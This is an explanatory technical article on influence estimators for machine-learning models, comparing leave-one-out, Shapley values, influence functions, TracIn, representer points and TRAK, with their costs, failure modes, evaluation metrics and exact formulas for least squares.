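# Influence estimators for particular models and data types: accuracy, cost and generality

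## What an influence estimator measures and what it can be specialised to

An influence estimator estimates how much each training example affected some aspect of a machine-learning model's behaviour. The wider subject is also called data attribution or data valuation. People use influence estimators to find wrongly labelled data, to look for examples planted by an attacker, and to explain individual predictions. Some estimators work on almost any model. Others exploit the structure of one family of models, such as ensembles of decision trees, or of one kind of data, such as text. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) conjectured in their survey of the field, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, that general estimators sacrifice speed and accuracy for flexibility, and that specialised ones could do much better.

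*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical case, in which an image classifier recognised animals with over 90 per cent accuracy but misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the paper's method ranked the same four training images among those that pushed the model most strongly away from "antelope". The four images show antelopes but are labelled as another animal, such as zebra or elephant. Yeh and colleagues attribute the errors to these labels, which they say led the network to suppress the antelope class when small antelopes appear beside a large object. The direct test would be to delete the four images, retrain the model and check how it classifies the 12 photographs. Most influence estimators are designed to predict the result of such an experiment without running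 it.

A *training example* is one item of the data that a model learned from, here a photograph with its label. The *query* is the single prediction or output whose causes someone wants to find. A model's parameters, $\theta$, are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its *loss* on an example, $L(z;\theta)$, is a number that grows with the model's error. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the training set. The *gradient* of the loss, $\nabla L$, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The *Hessian*, $H$, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how the gradient of that average changes as the parameters change. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, which is too many to store for a large network.

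### Five measures of influence

Leave-one-out (LOO) is the oldest and simplest measure. Remove one training example $z_i$ from the training set $D$, retrain, and compare the loss on the query $q$:

$$I_{\text{LOO}}(z_i,q)=L(q;\theta_{D\setminus z_i})-L(q;\theta_D)$$

A positive score means the example helped, since the loss is higher without it. Scoring all $n$ training examples takes $n+1$ training runs. Two runs on the same data can produce different models, so a careful measurement averages over several runs.

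*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that LOO can miss the influence of near-identical training examples. If the training set contains two of them, deleting one probably changes nothing, although the two together matter.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging an example's effect over every possible subset $S$ of the other data, with equal weight for each subset size:

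$$I_{\text{SV}}(z_i,q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus z_i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[L(q;\theta_S)-L(q;\theta_{S\cup z_i})\big]$$

Suppose the training set is two identical examples, and the model has loss 0 on the query if it has seen at least one of them and loss 1 otherwise. Each copy has a LOO score of 0. Its Shapley value is ½, the average of the 1 by which it lowers the loss when added to the empty set and the 0 by which it lowers the loss when added to the other copy. Ghorbani and Zou, who brought Shapley values to machine learning in *Data Shapley* (2019), argued for them on grounds of fairness and objected that LOO does not meet the conditions for an equitable valuation. However, Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey lists LOO among the measures that give nothing to an example that never matters and equal scores to interchangeable ones. The two measures differ on the copies because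 Shapley values always add up to the total improvement (½ + ½ = 1), and LOO scores need not.

An influence function replaces retraining with calculus. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a classic technique from robust statistics and applied it to modern models. Give one training example a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average loss. If the loss is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and training has reached the bottom, the best parameters shift at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$. Removing the example amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. The chain rule then turns the shift in parameters into a change in the query's loss:

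$$I_{\text{IF}}(z_i,q)=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q;\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$$

The score is large when the loss gradients of the training example and the query point in similar directions. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which changing the parameters only slightly raises the loss on the rest of the data.

Koh and Liang tested this on a problem where they had planted the cause. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children so that three of the four who remained had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not show why, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. For a randomly chosen misclassified child, the influence function ranked the four training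 children highest, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. They also compared the formula's estimates with the results of retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits, and their correlation was 0.86 for a network of 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging.

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, starts from a different quantity. Each time training uses an example, the parameters move and the query's loss changes a little. In its ideal form, TracIn adds up the changes that occur on the steps using $z_i$. If each step uses one example, the scores of all training examples then sum exactly to the fall in the query's loss between the start and the end of training. Since a step moves the parameters by the learning rate $\eta$ times the example's gradient, a product of two gradients approximates each change. The practical version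 takes that product only at saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$:

$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z_i,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{k}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(q;\theta_t)$$

No deletion enters into this, and two identical copies get identical scores.

Representer points, the method behind the antelope case, rest on the fact that the last layer of most neural networks is linear. Yeh and colleagues train that layer with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of its weights until the gradient is zero. At such a point the weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' features, so the network's score for each class, before conversion to a probability, splits into one term per training example:

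$$I_{\text{RP}}(z_i,q)=\alpha_i\,f_i^{\top}f_q,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L(z_i;\theta)}{\partial \Phi(z_i)}$$

Here $f_i$ and $f_q$ are the features that reach the last layer for the training example and the query, and $\Phi(z_i)$ is the vector of class scores for the training example. Intuitively, the formula is a weighted similarity, in which a training example counts if it resembles the query and the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output for that example is still nonzero. The result explains a class score, whereas the other four formulas explain a loss. The five methods therefore have different targets, and anyone who claims that one of them is accurate has to say for which target.

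### Groups of examples

Group influence is the joint effect of removing a set of training examples. It can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The two copies above each have a LOO score of 0, but their group influence is 1. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the true group effect of related examples is often larger than the sum.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that the problem arises even in ordinary linear regression. In one constructed dataset, the two points with the largest individual effects lie far from the fitted line, yet removing a different pair, whose input values are unusual, changes the result more. The paper calls this amplification. In another dataset, the two points with the largest individual effects partly cancel, so removing both changes the result less than removing one of them. Both failures come from choosing a set by its members' individual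 effects. This method is provably correct when no point's outcome affects the fitted value at any other point, but a single exception can make it fail.

Influence functions are harder to apply to groups, because the formula describes a very small change to the training data and deleting a large group is a large change. Koh and Liang left this as an open question in 2017. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that, for many kinds of group in real datasets, the predicted effects correlated well with the actual effects even where the predicted sizes were badly off. It also showed theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general. An influence function may therefore be good enough to identify which of several data sources mattered most without reliably estimating how much it mattered. *Finding Most Influential Sets*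 (2026) offers an exact search for the most influential set of a given size, but only for effects that take the form of a ratio, as they do in some linear models.

### The deletion test and the linear datamodeling score

Researchers mostly judge estimators by retraining on a small number of subsets. In a deletion test, they remove the examples that an estimator ranks as most influential for a query, retrain, and measure how much the model's output on the query changes. A larger change than random deletion produces counts in the estimator's favour. The result depends only on the top of the ranking, and because the examples are removed together, it includes any amplification or cancellation among them. Perfect leave-one-out (LOO) scores can do worse on this test than a cruder method's, because LOO gives both copies of a duplicated example a score of zero and they stay in the training set.

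The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random subsets instead. The tester draws subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, often half of it at a time, and trains a model on each. For each subset, the estimator's prediction is the sum of the scores $\tau$ of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between these sums and the actual outputs $f$ of the retrained models, usually averaged over many queries:

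$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(q;\theta_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau(z_i,q)\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

An LDS of 1 means that the estimator put all the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means that its order is unrelated to the actual one. In *TRAK* (2023), Park and colleagues used the LDS to evaluate their own estimator. They treated datamodels, which are regressions fitted directly to the outputs of many retrained models, as a kind of "oracle" for how high the score can go.

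An estimator gets a high LDS by accurately predicting the sum of many contributions, so all its scores matter, not just the highest. The LDS rarely tests what happens when all the examples a query depends on are removed together. If a query depends on ten related examples, a random half of the data leaves out all ten only about once in a thousand draws. A method can therefore do well on the LDS and poorly on a deletion test, or the reverse.

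Neither metric tests the size of the estimates, since multiplying every score by ten changes neither result. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows why this matters. TRAK treats the model as linear in its parameters and compresses the gradients by random projection. The linear approximation introduces substantial error, but the scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Too much compression can remove even that separation. The paper's proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most large networks.

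Another check takes less computation because it needs no retraining on subsets. Researchers deliberately corrupt some labels, rank the training set by each example's influence on itself, and see how early the corrupted examples appear. Garima and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and compared three methods using only the network's last layer. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained over 80 per cent of the changed labels, against under 50 per cent for influence functions and representer points. Hammoudeh and Lowd call such experiments contrived and note that specialised tools for cleaning labels already exist. The check is also a weak guide to how well an estimator explains a prediction, because an estimator can detect a bad label without correctly identifying which queries it affected.

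### What "general" can mean

An estimator may be general because it fits many model families, because it works across many types of data and task, or because one initial computation can be reused for many queries. It can have one of these properties without the others. Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison of methods has a row close to each property, although the closest row for data and tasks records whether a method handles generative models, which produce text or images instead of a label.

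| Method | Any model family | Generative models | One cost serves many queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | yes | no | yes |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes |
| Influence function | no | no | no |
| TracIn | no | yes | yes |
| Representer points | no | no | no |

The middle column is now dated. The survey itself says that methods based on retraining extend to unsupervised learning, so LOO could in principle be used there too. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a good deal of later work on scaling influence functions to large generative models.

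Garima and colleagues call TracIn "agnostic of architecture, domain and task", which is true among models that learn by gradient descent. LOO also applies, unchanged, to models that do not, such as random forests. The last column concerns what happens when a second query arrives. Someone who has kept all $n+1$ models from a LOO experiment only has to run them on the new query, whereas an influence function in its basic form needs a fresh calculation with the inverse Hessian. A method marked "no" can still be fast. On CIFAR-10, Yeh and colleagues needed about 7 seconds of preparation and then a tenth of a second per query for representer points, compared with an average of 267 seconds per query for influence functions.

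In the conjecture, specialisation means giving up breadth in the first or second column. An estimator for one model family can use how that family turns data into predictions, as representer points do with the linear last layer. An estimator for one data type can use how that data divides into parts. Text, for example, divides into tokens (words or fragments of words), and Deng and colleagues list methods that assign influence to single tokens and others that assign it to whole groups or domains of data.

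### The conjecture

Near the end of their survey, first posted in 2022 and published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024, Hammoudeh and Lowd conjecture that the scalability and accuracy of influence estimators "may significantly improve" with more specialisation. They write that estimators that ignore the application are useful, but that their flexibility "limits their scalability and accuracy". The conjecture takes up a few sentences under the heading of scalability, after they note that scoring the training set for one query can take several hours.

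The survey includes no experiment on this point, and it cites one existing method specialised to a model family and one specialised to a data type. The first computes influence in a nearest-neighbour classifier that stands in for a deep network. The second is a version of TracIn that uses only the word-embedding layer of a language model. Earlier pages of the survey describe several estimators for decision trees, so it contains more evidence than these two citations suggest. The nearest-neighbour method is also an awkward example, because its speed comes from analysing a different model from the one in use.

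LOO by retraining works for every model family and is exact apart from the randomness of training, so flexibility cannot by itself make a method inaccurate. But retraining is slow, and the conjecture about accuracy is more plausible when the amount of computing is fixed. An estimator that uses the structure of a model or data type should then come closer to the result of retraining than one that does not. A fair test would use the same model, amount of computing and standard of accuracy for each estimator. The choice of standard could decide the outcome, since a specialised estimator that computes LOO exactly would still miss the two copies.

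## Why estimators that fit any model are slow or inaccurate

Some general estimators retrain the model on altered data and compare the results. They require almost no assumptions about the model, but they need a great many training runs. Others use gradients from one or a few runs to predict what retraining would do. They need much less compute, but their formulas rest on assumptions that deep networks usually violate.

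### What retraining costs

The table shows how many training runs it takes to score every training example in a dataset of $n$ examples and in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000.

| Method | Training runs | On CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ | 50,001 |
| Shapley value, exact | up to $2^n$ | about $10^{15{,}051}$ |
| Shapley value, from random orderings | about $n^2$ | about 2.5 billion |
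| Random subsets | chosen by the user | 4,000 |

The third row is Ghorbani and Zou's approximation. They put the training set in a random order, train one model on the first example, another on the first two, and so on, and credit each example with the fall in loss when it is added. They repeat this with new orderings until each example's average credit settles. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, that usually takes about $n$ orderings of $n$ models each. Ghorbani and Zou also proposed a faster version that trains each model for a single gradient step, but it is usually somewhat less accurate.

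The last row is Feldman and Zhang's method, which the survey calls Downsampling. They train several thousand models, each on a random 70 per cent of the data. An example's influence is the average loss on the query among models trained without the example, minus the average among models trained with it. Every model provides information about every example, so the number of runs need not grow with the dataset. Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 models for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet. The result is an average over training runs, so it describes the training procedure rather than the particular model in use.

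Random subsets are much less efficient for groups. A random 70 per cent of the data leaves out all ten examples in a given group about six times in a million draws, so 4,000 models will almost certainly include none trained without that group. Datamodels, the regressions fitted to the outputs of retrained models, also need many models to be accurate, tens or even hundreds of thousands according to *TRAK*.

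Retraining methods do nearly all their computation before the first query, so they may need less in total than a gradient method if there are many queries. But for a large language model, even a second training run may require too much computation.

Each LOO score also has to be averaged over several runs, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Suppose a query's loss has a standard deviation of $s$ from run to run, and removing one example changes the average loss by $s/10$. The difference between two averages of $m$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/m}$, so it takes 800 runs with the example and 800 without it to bring the error down to half the effect. The 800 runs on the full dataset can be reused for every example, but each example needs its own 800 runs without it. Measuring LOO this precisely for all 50,000 training examples in CIFAR-10 would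 therefore take about 40 million runs.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, showed how large this problem can be on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. They gave a trained network two more passes through the full dataset, without removing any images. The loss fell by 0.679 on one of their two test images and rose by 0.066 on the other. They conclude that such changes can outweigh the effect of removing a single image, and suggest measuring the influence of groups instead. So for a large dataset, even the LOO scores that researchers use to judge accuracy may be mostly noise.

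### Where the assumptions of gradient methods fail

Influence functions need two conditions that come in at different steps of the derivation. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average training loss. If a training example $z_i$ gets extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameters $\theta_\epsilon$ satisfy

$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$, gives

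$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_i;\theta)=0.$$

The trained model satisfies the first equation at $\epsilon=0$ only if the gradient of its training loss is zero. People often stop training before that point, to save compute or avoid overfitting. Solving the second equation requires an invertible Hessian, and the solution describes a minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains why modern networks meet the requirements of neither equation. They have many equally good optima, and training usually ends at none of them, so the Hessian is singular (has no inverse) or indefinite (the loss curves downwards in some directions).

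The usual fix is damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. In a direction with curvature $h$, this changes the estimated shift in the parameters from $g/h$ to $g/(h+\lambda)$, where $g$ is the example's gradient in that direction. If $h$ is 0.0001 and $\lambda$ is 0.001, the estimate shrinks by a factor of 11. The right $\lambda$ is hard to know without retraining, and Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the calculation can diverge if $\lambda$ is too small.

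The Hessian also makes influence functions slow. Inverting it directly takes time proportional to $p^3$ for a model with $p$ parameters. Koh and Liang avoided this by approximating only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient, but this is still slow. General methods need not be this slow. The survey describes a later technique that keeps only the Hessian's dominant directions and is a thousand to ten thousand times faster. It has been applied to networks with up to about 300 million parameters and is not specialised to one architecture.

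TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent, though not convexity or convergence. Most large models are trained with more elaborate update rules. With momentum, each step repeats part of the previous ones, so an example keeps moving the parameters in later steps. Adam, a popular optimiser, also rescales the step separately for each parameter. Garima and colleagues acknowledge that other optimisers need a different formula, but they expect the version that uses checkpoints to keep the same form.

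"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" also tested TracIn's linear approximation on a network of 240,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. The predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change, so the approximation works well for single steps. Using only a few checkpoints is less accurate. Gradients are small by the end of training, and one checkpoint from the middle reproduced the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. These experiments don't show whether TracIn predicts the result of retraining, which it was not designed to do.

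Representer points train the last layer further so that it converges, but they ignore the earlier layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that this can hide the cause of a prediction. In their experiments on planted malicious training examples, some attacks were clearly visible in a network's last layer and others only in its first, even with the same architecture and dataset. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that last-layer features can be "too reductive".

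### The low-loss penalty

All these gradient methods multiply vectors together, so a score can be large because two vectors point the same way or because one of them is long. The length depends strongly on how well the model has learned the example. By the chain rule, with $f$ the model's output,

$$\nabla L(z;\theta)=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,\nabla f(z;\theta).$$

For a classifier with two classes, the first factor has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided about an example and 0.01 when it classifies the example correctly with 99 per cent confidence, so it is 50 times smaller for the well-learned example. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this effect the low-loss penalty.

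As a result, outliers and mislabelled examples can rank at the top for every query, while the ordinary examples that taught the model to answer a particular query appear to have no influence. This also helps explain why gradient methods do well at finding corrupted labels, a test that favours methods that give high scores to high-loss examples.

One remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. This discards information, since longer gradients do move the parameters further. Another remedy, RelatIF, divides an influence function's score by the size of the parameter shift that the example causes, but it needs a separate inverse-Hessian calculation for every training example. *TRAK* compared several estimators' scores with those of datamodels on CIFAR-10. Normalising the gradients raised TracIn's rank correlation with datamodels only from 0.00 to 0.03,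 and influence functions also had a correlation of 0.03.

An example that the model has learned by the end of training may have had a large gradient near the start. TracIn can capture some of that early influence if it uses early checkpoints, but a method that uses only the final parameters cannot.

### The dispute over influence functions

Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects in one small network. Basu and colleagues tested whether this held for other networks. For each query, they compared influence-function scores with the result of removing a training example and continuing to train from the trained parameters. This takes less compute than retraining from scratch, and they reported similar correlations from both procedures.

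They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and a network small enough for them to calculate the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 when they trained it without. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Since the Hessian was exact, errors in approximating it cannot explain these results.

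For handwritten digits, they scored the 40 training examples ranked most influential on the highest-loss test image. With weight decay, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network of 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for LeNet (44,000 parameters) and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.69 for LeNet to 0.36 for ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the correlations for both test images were below 0.15, but the noise described above makes that result hard to interpret.

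The effect of weight decay was less consistent than the Iris experiment suggests. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.42 when the network was trained with weight decay and 0.69 when it was trained without it. Correlations also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 in the smallest digit network. The comparison of architectures used only two test images for each network, so some of the differences between architectures may be due to the choice of images.

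Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters. A network with many optima can end up at a different one each time.
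- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
- The non-convergence gap arises because further training would change an unfinished model even if nobody removed an example.
- The linearisation error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line.
- The solver error comes from approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

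Bae and colleagues regard only the last two as errors. The other three are differences between the question that people ask and the one that the formula answers. To make the second question precise, they defined the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\theta^s$ are the parameters when training stops, the PBRF for removing $z_i$ is

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(f(x_j;\theta),f(x_j;\theta^s)\big)-\frac1n L(z_i;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

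Here $x_j$ is the input of training example $j$, and $D_j$ measures how far the model's output on that example has moved. For squared-error loss, $D_j$ is the squared distance between the new and old outputs. The PBRF raises the loss on one example while keeping the parameters and the predictions on the training set close to what they were.

For each network, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the changes in test loss that the influence function predicted with three measured changes. The table gives the rank correlations for handwritten digits.

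| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, a rank correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45 could easily be due to chance. The correlations with retraining from scratch all fall within that range, while those with the PBRF all fall outside it. In most networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller than the other three parts.

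These correlations with retraining are worse than those of Basu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Basu and colleagues mostly tested the highest-ranked training examples. When they tested lower-ranked ones in their small network, the correlations also dropped sharply. A random training example usually has a tiny effect, which noise can easily hide. Bae and colleagues also found no strong relation between depth and any of the five parts, which conflicts with Basu and colleagues' findings on depth.

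The reply explains the failure, but influence functions still poorly predict how a model would behave if it were retrained without an example. Bae and colleagues argue that many uses, such as finding wrong labels, do not need that prediction, and that the PBRF is a better target for an unfinished model because it leaves out the effect of training for longer. Their defence is weaker for groups of examples, because the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew as they removed more examples.

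Later work has mostly accepted the first paper's finding and the second paper's explanation. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), still considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the procedures that researchers use to validate the method. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) listed four papers that had found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks, and adopted the PBRF as its target. It also replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the network's curvature and so has no negative curvature for the usual losses. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), states that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a classical way to avoid the original's unrealistic assumptions.

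### TRAK, a general method designed for scale

Park and colleagues designed *TRAK* to come close to the accuracy of datamodels with far fewer training runs. Their method turns a neural network into a logistic regression, for which a good approximation to LOO has existed for decades.

It starts by choosing an output to explain. For a classifier, this is $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. TRAK replaces $f$ with a linear approximation around the trained parameters $\theta^*$:

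$$\hat f(z;\theta)=f(z;\theta^*)+\nabla f(z;\theta^*)^\top(\theta-\theta^*)$$

This is now a logistic regression in which each example's input is its gradient, $g_i=\nabla f(z_i;\theta^*)$. The gradient has one entry per network parameter, possibly billions, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix $P$ to get a shorter vector $\phi_i=P^\top g_i$ with $k$ entries. Random projections approximately preserve the dot products between vectors, which the regression depends on. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, $k$ was between 1,000 and 4,000.

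The score then comes from a simplified version of the LOO approximation for logistic regression:

$$\tau(z_i,q)=\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of the training examples, and $p_i$ is the model's probability for the correct class of $z_i$. An influence function with the Gauss–Newton matrix leads to the same formula. The formula contains the factor $1-p_i$, so the low-loss penalty applies here too.

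TRAK repeats the calculation for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and averages the two parts of the formula, $\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i$ and $1-p_i$, separately before multiplying them. This reduces the noise from training. It should also soften the low-loss penalty, because some of the models were not trained on the example and predict it less confidently. The subsets also help with duplicates, since some contain only one of the copies. Finally, TRAK shrinks all scores towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero, assuming that most predictions depend on few training examples. Park and colleagues choose the amount of shrinkage that gives the best linear datamodeling score (LDS), so the method is partly tuned to the metric they use to evaluate it.

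Park and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK can be as effective as datamodels while being 100 to 1,000 times faster. Its LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.355 with 100 separately trained models and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from only five training runs. TRAK also works beyond classification, for example on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For a given image and caption, they removed the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, under half a per cent of the data, and retrained the model. The similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36. Removing the 400 most similar pairs lowered it by only 0.11, and removing the pairs that TracIn scored highest had no significant effect.

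An LDS of 0.355 is still far from 1, and methods that differentiate through all of training have since scored higher. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* traces TRAK's errors to particular steps. The linear approximation introduces an error of the same order as the influence itself, whereas the LOO formula adds almost none. Projection does harm because it shrinks large influences more than small ones. If the model has $d$ parameters, an example's influence on itself shrinks to about $k/d$ of its original size, but its influence on an unrelated query shrinks only to about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

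The paper tested this on a model with 200 parameters by dividing the 5th percentile of self-influence by the 95th percentile of influence on unrelated queries. A ratio above 1 means that the two sets of values barely overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influence, 1.11 with $k$ at half of $d$, and 0.42 with $k$ at a tenth of $d$. Real applications use far smaller fractions, since $k$ is in the thousands and $d$ is in the millions or more. The theorems do not cover models of that size, so it is unclear how much of TRAK's remaining error comes from projection.

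TRAK applies to differentiable models in general, but not to a random forest, which has no gradients. Each new type of task also requires a suitable choice of $f$.

### Four ways in which known structure can help

For a nearest-neighbour classifier, a closed-form formula can replace retraining. The classifier labels a query by a vote among the $k$ closest training examples, so an example's effect depends only on the labels and on the order of distances to the query. The Shapley value's sum over $2^n$ subsets can then be computed exactly in a single pass through a sorted list. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the running time as proportional to $n\log n$, or roughly 800,000 steps for 50,000 examples.

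Estimating influence takes less computation when each example affects only a small part of the model. In a decision tree, every training example ends up in one leaf. LeafRefit recalculates only the values in the leaves, which gives exact LOO scores for tree ensembles unless removing the example would have changed a branch. Similarly, the word-embedding layer of a language model stores a separate vector for each token, so the version of TracIn for that layer compares only the tokens that appear in both the training example and the query. In BERT-Base, an early language model, the layer has 23 million parameters, but two passages with ten tokens in common share fewer than 8,000 of them.

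A smaller stand-in model can make an exact method practical when the real model lacks the structure the method needs. For instance, the nearest-neighbour formula can be applied to features extracted from a deep network. The result is exact for the stand-in, but it describes the network only to the extent that both models depend on their training data in the same way.

An estimator can also follow the training rule more closely. Gradient-boosted trees learn by adding one tree after another, so BoostIn adapts TracIn's sum of changes to those steps. For neural networks, HyDRA tracks how a small change in an example's weight alters the parameters throughout training, including the effects of momentum and weight decay. Its full version also accounts for how each change alters later gradients, which makes it about 1,000 times slower than the simplified version. HyDRA is not limited to one architecture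 or type of data, so an estimator can match training more closely without being specialised in the sense of the conjecture.

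## Exact influence in linear and nearest-neighbour models

For linear regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers, short formulas give exactly the same answer as retraining. Nobody has such a formula for neural networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that finding the exact effect of one training example on a multilayer network can be NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for the worst case.

### Least squares and leverage

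Influence analysis began with linear regression, where statisticians wanted to know how far a single outlier could move the fit. One example with an extreme enough label can move a least-squares fit arbitrarily far.

Least squares predicts a label $y$ from features $x$ as $\hat y=x^\top\theta$. It chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared residuals $e_i=y_i-\hat y_i$. If the rows of $X$ are the training examples' features, the solution is $\theta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. This is linear in the labels, so raising $y_i$ by one unit always raises the model's prediction for example $i$ by the same amount, which statisticians call the example's leverage:

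$$h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$$

Leverage lies between 0 and 1. It is all that is needed to work out how the model would predict an example that it had not been trained on. Suppose someone removes example $i$ and refits the model, which now predicts $\hat y_{(i)}$ for that example. If they put the example back with $\hat y_{(i)}$ as its label, the fit stays the same, because the model already predicts that label perfectly. The refitted model is therefore also the least-squares fit to the full dataset with $y_i$ changed to $\hat y_{(i)}$. By the definition of leverage,

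$$\hat y_{(i)}-\hat y_i=h_i\,(\hat y_{(i)}-y_i).$$

Rearranging gives the deleted residual, which is the error on the example when the model has not seen it:

$$y_i-\hat y_{(i)}=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}$$

The same argument gives the change in the parameters:

$$\theta_{D\setminus z_i}-\theta_D=-\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}$$

The new parameters give the new prediction for any query, and therefore the exact leave-one-out (LOO) score. One matrix inversion is enough for all training examples and queries.

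The least-squares line through the origin for the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6) has $X^\top X=1+4+9=14$ and slope $(1+4+18)/14=23/14$, or about 1.643. The table shows the effect of removing each point in turn.

| Point removed | Residual | Leverage | Deleted residual | Change in slope | Influence function's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | −0.643 | 1/14 | −0.692 | +0.049 | +0.046 |
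| (2,2) | −1.286 | 4/14 | −1.800 | +0.257 | +0.184 |
| (3,6) | 1.071 | 9/14 | 3.000 | −0.643 | −0.230 |

Without the third point, the slope is exactly 1, so the change is −0.643. The first-order influence function omits the factor $1-h_i$ from the denominator of the exact formula and predicts −0.230, or 36 per cent of the true change. It treats $X^\top X$ as fixed, although removing the third point reduces it from 14 to 5.

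The residuals alone also do not identify the outlier, (3,6). The point (2,2) has the largest residual, because (3,6) pulls the line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual and enlarges the others. Dividing each residual by $1-h_i$ makes the one for (3,6) the largest.

The error can be even larger for the loss. Removing the third point raises the squared error on that point from 1.15 to 9, an increase of 7.85, but the influence function predicts an increase of only 1.48. Using the exact change in slope raises the prediction only to 4.13, because the formula also treats the squared error as linear in the slope. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives how much of an example's effect on its own loss each formula captures as leverage approaches 1. The share is proportional to $(1-h_i)^2$ for the influence function and to $1-h_i$ for the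 version with the leverage correction. An exact answer requires recalculating the loss with the new parameters.

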